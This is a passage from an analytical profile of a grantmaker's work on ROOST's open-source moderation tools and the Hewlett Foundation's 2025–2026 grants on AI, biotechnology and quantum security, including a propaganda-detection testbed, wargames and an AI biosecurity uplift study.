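ROOST's moderation program Coop began as Cove, a paid service from a startup with customers such as Notion. ROOST acquired the technology in July 2025. According to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026), rebuilding the code was harder than buying it. Cove's own staff had always run the service, so ROOST spent months rebuilding it for customers to run themselves. ROOST released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0, with built-in reporting of child abuse material, in June. On 9 November, the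 Digital Public Goods Alliance added Coop to its registry of open technology that serves the public.

Osprey reached version 1.0 early in 2026. When ROOST released version 1.1 later that year, the engine was processing more than 50 million events a day for Bluesky and others. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix, an open messaging network, as users. The volume shows that the software works at a large scale, but its use by these three is limited evidence of demand, because Discord built the engine and the other two had been ROOST's partners since the launch.

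Kyodo, a messaging platform that is not on ROOST's partner list, is closer to the small company that Sugarman had in mind. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo set up Coop within days and runs it for $260 a month, 60 percent less than the alternatives. In two weeks, Coop found 19 threats to child safety that the company believes it would have missed. ROOST published this customer story about its own product, and it gives no figure for false alarms. Still, a very small team can afford $260 a month, which addresses the complaint about cost that led to ROOST.

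Nobody yet knows how accurate the detection tools are across different platforms. On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced a study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, to find out. ROOST calls the research independent, but Portnoff sat on its technical design committee in June, so outsiders will want to see the data as well as the conclusions.

### Dependence on technology companies

Published criticism of ROOST is scarce. Platformer welcomed the launch but noted that many social platforms, including Meta, Reddit and Snap, had not joined. ROOST can still use Meta's code, because Coop connects to Meta's open-source image-matching system. Some of the praise comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, where Sugarman is a board member. The institute's *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* promotes a supportive article by one of its staff.

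ROOST is open to the same criticism as the Oversight Board, that an organisation meant to improve the technology industry depends on the industry's money. François partly answered this in her launch letter, where she wrote that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization" and pointed to its philanthropic founders. In December 2025 she added, in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, that the directors would protect its independence. The membership of ROOST's board mostly supports this. Of the ten directors listed in June 2026, only Smith and a child safety leader at Google worked for companies that had founded ROOST. Founding companies had more weight on the technical committee, where Roblox, Discord and OpenAI employees held three of the eight seats.

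A platform that downloads Osprey or Coop can keep running it whatever happens to ROOST or its donors, though somebody would have to pay for maintenance. OpenAI's new classifier is free only to organisations that OpenAI approves. OpenAI has good reason to be careful about who can use software that recognises abuse images, but the restriction leaves small platforms relying on its continued goodwill, much as Discord relied on Smyte until Twitter bought it.

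## Return to Hewlett and the $100 million programme on AI and other emerging technologies

Sugarman returned to the Hewlett Foundation on 14 April 2025 as Director of Special Projects. Most of the foundation's money goes through programmes with settled subjects, such as education and climate change. The Special Projects portfolio funds work outside those programmes: one-off opportunities, joint grants with other donors, and subjects that the foundation may want to enter. He helps the foundation's president, the physicist Amber D. Miller, manage it. When the foundation announced his appointment, Miller praised his experience in "scoping and scaling new grantmaking efforts", which suggests she wanted him to start new grantmaking. Fifteen months later, the foundation announced a $100 million programme on the security risks of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, with Sugarman in charge of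 setting it up.

That is a modest sum for Hewlett, which has an endowment of more than $14 billion and makes $600 million to $700 million in grants a year, according to Lidji's *Amber Miller, President of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*. Spread evenly over five years, the $100 million would be about 3 percent of those grants. But it is five times what Kramer and his colleagues first requested for five years of the Cyber Initiative.

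Besides his seat at ROOST, Sugarman sits on the boards of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and Girl Security, a nonprofit that prepares girls and young women for careers in national security. He is also a member of the Aspen Institute's Global Cybersecurity Group, which brings together experts from government, companies and nonprofits.

IST is the closest of these to his job at Hewlett. It received $50,000 from the Cyber Initiative in 2018 and another $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation in June 2022, when Born ran the initiative and Sugarman worked for the Oversight Board. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Giving Tuesday 2026* (2026), its recent work includes AI policy and nuclear risk, and one project examines how militaries might use AI in nuclear command and control. IST would therefore be a natural candidate for a grant from Sugarman's new programme,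 but he would have to stay out of that decision. None of the three grants described below went to IST.

### The exploratory grants

In February 2026 the foundation announced $10 million in exploratory grants, which let it try out a subject before its board commits to a strategy. The earliest known grant, to Vanderbilt University, had started on 1 October 2025, less than six months after Sugarman arrived. The board approved a strategy only in July 2026. The foundation therefore committed far less money before seeing any results than it did with its 2014 university grants.

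Miller explained the grants in an opinion article that April, RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight* (2026). She argues that government moves too slowly and industry too fast for either to manage the risks alone, and that independent institutions can help because they answer to neither. She writes that people could use AI tools today to take over hospitals, destroy power grids or commandeer thousands of traffic lights. She cites no cases in support, but the hospital example is plausible because criminals have used ransomware to shut down hospital computers for years.

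Miller's article and the foundation's July announcement name the same two recipients, Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution. Each received $2.5 million, together half of the first $10 million.

### Vanderbilt and the SIFT testbed

The Vanderbilt money supports the Wicked Problems Lab, led by Brett Goldstein, a research professor and former Pentagon official. The lab became known two months before the grant began, when Goldstein and the political scientist Brett Benson publicised internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state. The documents describe how GoLaxy collects data on people, builds profiles of them and writes propaganda tailored to them. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) reports that the company had apparently run such campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It had also profiled American political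 figures, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI Propaganda and Democracy* (2025).

Benson argues that propaganda used to need many people to write and sustain it, which limited how much a government could produce. He thinks the GoLaxy documents show that "those limits no longer apply". Goldstein adds that AI also makes it possible to tailor the message to its audience.

The lab is using Hewlett's money to build the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed, or SIFT, a closed environment for experiments on this kind of propaganda. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Vanderbilt University Institute of National Security Awarded $2.5 Million Grant* lists three functions: AI generates messages that imitate a hostile campaign, detection software tries to pick them out of genuine online conversations, and further analysis looks for patterns and coordination that connect the messages,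 to find the network behind them.

A big advantage of a testbed over studying real propaganda is that researchers know which messages are fake. In SIFT, the lab can plant the fake messages itself and count how many the software catches. On a social network, nobody can be sure which posts a machine wrote, so nobody knows how many a detector has missed.

It can also count the genuine posts that the software wrongly flags. In a hypothetical conversation of 10,000 posts, 100 of them fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the genuine posts would flag 90 fakes and 99 genuine posts, so more than half of the flagged posts would be genuine. This problem arises wherever fakes are rare, which is why SIFT also looks for networks. Fifty accounts posting in step look coordinated even when a single post is ambiguous. Sugarman had made much the same point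 about content moderation in 2024.

A detector trained on the lab's own imitations may do badly against a real adversary with different models and habits. Detecting propaganda also doesn't show whether it changes anyone's mind, and there is little good evidence on that question. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), one of the Cyber Initiative's anchor grantees, looked at 86 papers that predicted harm from AI-written propaganda and found only nine that claimed to measure its impact, all through one-off experiments on narrow topics. Researchers could improve on those experiments by using SIFT to test how people respond, but the three functions Vanderbilt lists are about producing and detecting messages.

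By 1 October 2027, when the grant ends, the lab plans to release SIFT to others who work against influence operations. It will have to choose recipients carefully, because software that writes convincing propaganda for tests could also help propagandists.

The grant also pays for work on other urgent security problems, and the lab invites outsiders to propose some by email. These loose terms resemble those of the flexible grants Sugarman favoured after 2017, and they make it harder to know what the money will buy. A student worker at the institute told The Vanderbilt Hustler that the money would first help to build the institute's reputation through its speaker series, workshops and an annual summit. He may not have seen the budget, but a new institute could easily use flexible money this way. Grantees often praise their grants, and Paul Nakasone, the retired general who founded the institute,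 called this one "a transformational investment".

### Hoover's Tech Futures Lab

The Hoover Institution is a think tank at Stanford, headed by the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and generally regarded as conservative. Choosing it fits with Sugarman's earlier efforts to fund institutions on the right.

Hoover's Tech Futures Lab focuses on the risk that a rival country, above all China, will make an advance that American officials have not prepared for, or that a new technology will spread in a way nobody expected. According to the Hoover Institution, the lab will run foresight exercises and wargames with scientists, investors, company leaders and officials, and publish what it learns. It wants some of its assessments to be contrarian.

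Hoover has not published a sample exercise with its plans, but organisers of such exercises usually start by writing a scenario. For example, a foreign laboratory might have built a quantum computer that can break common encryption, several years earlier than expected. Participants play the government, a bank or a cloud company and decide what to do, and the organisers change the situation in response. Afterwards, the organisers review where the players were slow or lacked information. They can then identify early signs for officials to watch for and steps that would have helped.

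Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, lead the lab. Maria Langan-Riekhof, who is helping to develop it, used to run the CIA's Red Cell, a unit set up after the 11 September 2001 attacks to challenge the agency's assumptions. Hewlett's money also supports Tech Track II, an annual meeting of officials, technology executives and academics that Zegart chairs with H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser.

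The people are well chosen for this work, but its results will be hard to judge. A wargame can show that a plan fails under certain conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. If an official changes a plan because of a wargame, the public will probably never hear of it. The evaluators of the Cyber Initiative had the same trouble tracing its influence on policy. SIFT will be easier to judge, because it can be tested on whether it detects planted messages.

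Zegart says that discussion of technology risk is too often "driven by fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture". Sugarman has not used such language in public.

### The Emerging Technology and Security Initiative

On 16 July 2026, at the Aspen Security Forum in Colorado, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which "aims to provide $100 million through 2031". It also planned another $10 million in exploratory grants for the rest of 2026, bringing the total for these grants to $20 million. This is probably in addition to the $100 million, because the foundation describes the new initiative as building on the exploratory grants. Quantum Computing Report's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100M Initiative Targeting AI, Biotechnology and Quantum Security* gives a budget of $20 million a year, which is the right average, but the foundation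 announced no yearly schedule.

One of the initiative's three priorities is to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals, from attackers who use AI. A town's water utility may have no full-time computer security staff. Attackers used to ignore most such places because breaking in took skilled labour, but AI can do much of that labour and try hundreds of utilities at once. A foundation cannot pay to protect them all, but it can fund free tools or volunteers who help. Hewlett also counts "the information ecosystem" as infrastructure, so SIFT fits here too. This is a loose use of the word, like the foundation's broad definition of cyber policy.

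The foundation also wants to reduce the risks that new technologies create, beginning with biotechnology and quantum computing. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that banks and governments rely on, and replacing that encryption takes years. The biological danger is harder to measure. Miller has written of a hostile actor who "can cook up smallpox in a desktop lab", but people disagree about how much AI helps somebody with little laboratory experience.

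A later Hewlett grant directly addresses that disagreement. On 12 September 2026 the foundation awarded $3.4 million to Stephen Turner and colleagues at the University of Virginia. The UVA School of Data Science's announcement, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, does not mention the initiative, but the subject matches this priority so closely that the money most likely comes from Sugarman's programme.

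Turner is asking whether benchmark scores are a good guide to danger. Companies and governments judge a model's biological risk largely by how well it answers test questions, but this may have little to do with what a person can achieve with its help. The team plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields, from upper-level undergraduates to first-year graduate students, and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups will write or correct laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, one using a leading AI model and the other using only web search. The company Signature Science will score the protocols and try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. All the work will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

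This is the most rigorous design among the three grants. Students are assigned at random, so a difference between the groups should come from the AI and not from the students' ability. The laboratory staff don't know who wrote each protocol, so their expectations can't affect the scores. Still, biology students are not complete beginners, and a good protocol for a harmless microbe is only one of many steps towards a weapon. Many search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, so the team will have to keep those from the second group or the comparison will understate what AI adds.

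Two of Turner's colleagues, Tom Hartvigsen and Chirag Agarwal, will also test whether they can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making it less useful. This comes closest to technical AI safety research of all the work that Sugarman's programme is known or likely to have funded, because it would alter the model itself instead of filtering its output.

The remaining priority is global governance, which for Hewlett means helping "U.S. states, allied governments, and other capable actors" to write rules for new technologies. A grant might pay engineers at a think tank to advise a state legislature on which safety tests to require of AI developers. The foundation also wants to support American leadership, which can conflict with this aim when an ally wants stricter rules than Washington does. The foundation did not explain in July what it would do in that case. None of the three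 known grants is mainly about governance, though Hoover's annual meeting comes fairly close.

### Sugarman's view of the AI debate

Sugarman's main public statement on AI from these two years is a short one in the July announcement. He complains that people in the debate often talk past each other and leave the public's most pressing questions unanswered, such as those about people's safety and what AI will do to their families and futures. He proposes "practical, evidence-based problem-solving" by funding experts who do creative work on security problems and bringing together people from government, industry and civil society who disagree or never talk.

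The Hewlett Foundation (2026) released a shorter version on a press wire on 21 July, with changes to Sugarman's words. In Ur Rehman's reprint, *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100 Million Initiative Supporting Quantum and Emerging Technology Security*, the quotation refers to funding work on "critical cybersecurity challenges" instead of "critical security challenges", which would leave out most of biotechnology. The shorter version also omits the complaint about people talking past each other and the statement that he is leading the initiative only "in its startup phase".

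He describes the debate more mildly than Miller does. She complains in her article that enthusiasts and "fearful doomerism" drown out everyone else, and she wants more attention for working people, political moderates and the regions that make and grow things. Sugarman doesn't say that either camp is wrong. He thinks, as he did at the Cyber Initiative, that the lack of contact between experts is itself a problem and that a foundation can fix it by introducing them.

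His priorities address only some of the questions he raises. A family worried about its hospital or bank account would benefit directly if the programme succeeds. But many people who ask how AI will affect their futures are thinking about their jobs or their children's schooling, and the initiative has no priority for either. That choice is defensible, since $100 million would be too little to cover all of those subjects well, but the programme does not cover everything promised in the statement.

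He also appears to have published nothing on loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or on alignment, the effort to make such systems do what their developers intend. The July announcement focuses on weaknesses that technology creates, "bad actors who would misuse them" and "near-term" solutions. Human misuse is a natural concern for somebody who spent a decade on hackers and online abuse. Defences against it may also stop some harmful AI agents, since a better-protected power grid is harder for anyone to break into. But such defences do little to prevent a developer from training a system with the wrong goals, and Sugarman has not explained publicly whether he left this problem to other funders or considers it less urgent.

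The foundation promises "constructive engagement with technology companies" while staying independent of them. Sugarman knows some of these companies well from his work at ROOST. His contacts there should help when a grantee needs access to a company's models or staff, but they could also make it awkward for him to fund a group that wants to investigate one of ROOST's donors.

### The search for a permanent head

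Sugarman's direct control of the programme should be temporary. In summer 2026 the foundation advertised for a *Head of Emerging Technology and Security Initiative* to run it, with applications due by 28 August. The job pays $360,000 to $400,000 a year and requires at least ten years of experience. Another listing limits it to five years, about the length of the programme. The new head will choose grantees, follow their work and get to know the field, including promising people who are "not yet getting enough airtime". The foundation does not appear to have named anyone by early December.

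The advertised job includes finding other donors to share the programme's cost. The Cyber Initiative failed most clearly at this, but the prospects are better now because AI already attracts many funders. In May 2026 Humanity AI, a fund shared by several donors, announced more than $18 million in grants, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). It reserved $10 million of that for an open call. Hewlett has not named a partner to share the cost of its own programme.

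The trade press has so far mostly repeated the initiative's announcement, and published criticism seems scarce, perhaps because there are few results to criticise. The exploratory grants are still running, and SIFT is not due for release until late 2027.

The new head will work within the Special Projects team, so Sugarman will probably keep some influence. He most likely also shaped much of the strategy the board approved in July, although the foundation has not credited an author. His successor will therefore start roughly where he did in 2015, with a plan other people wrote and grants they chose, but unlike him will still have most of the money to award.
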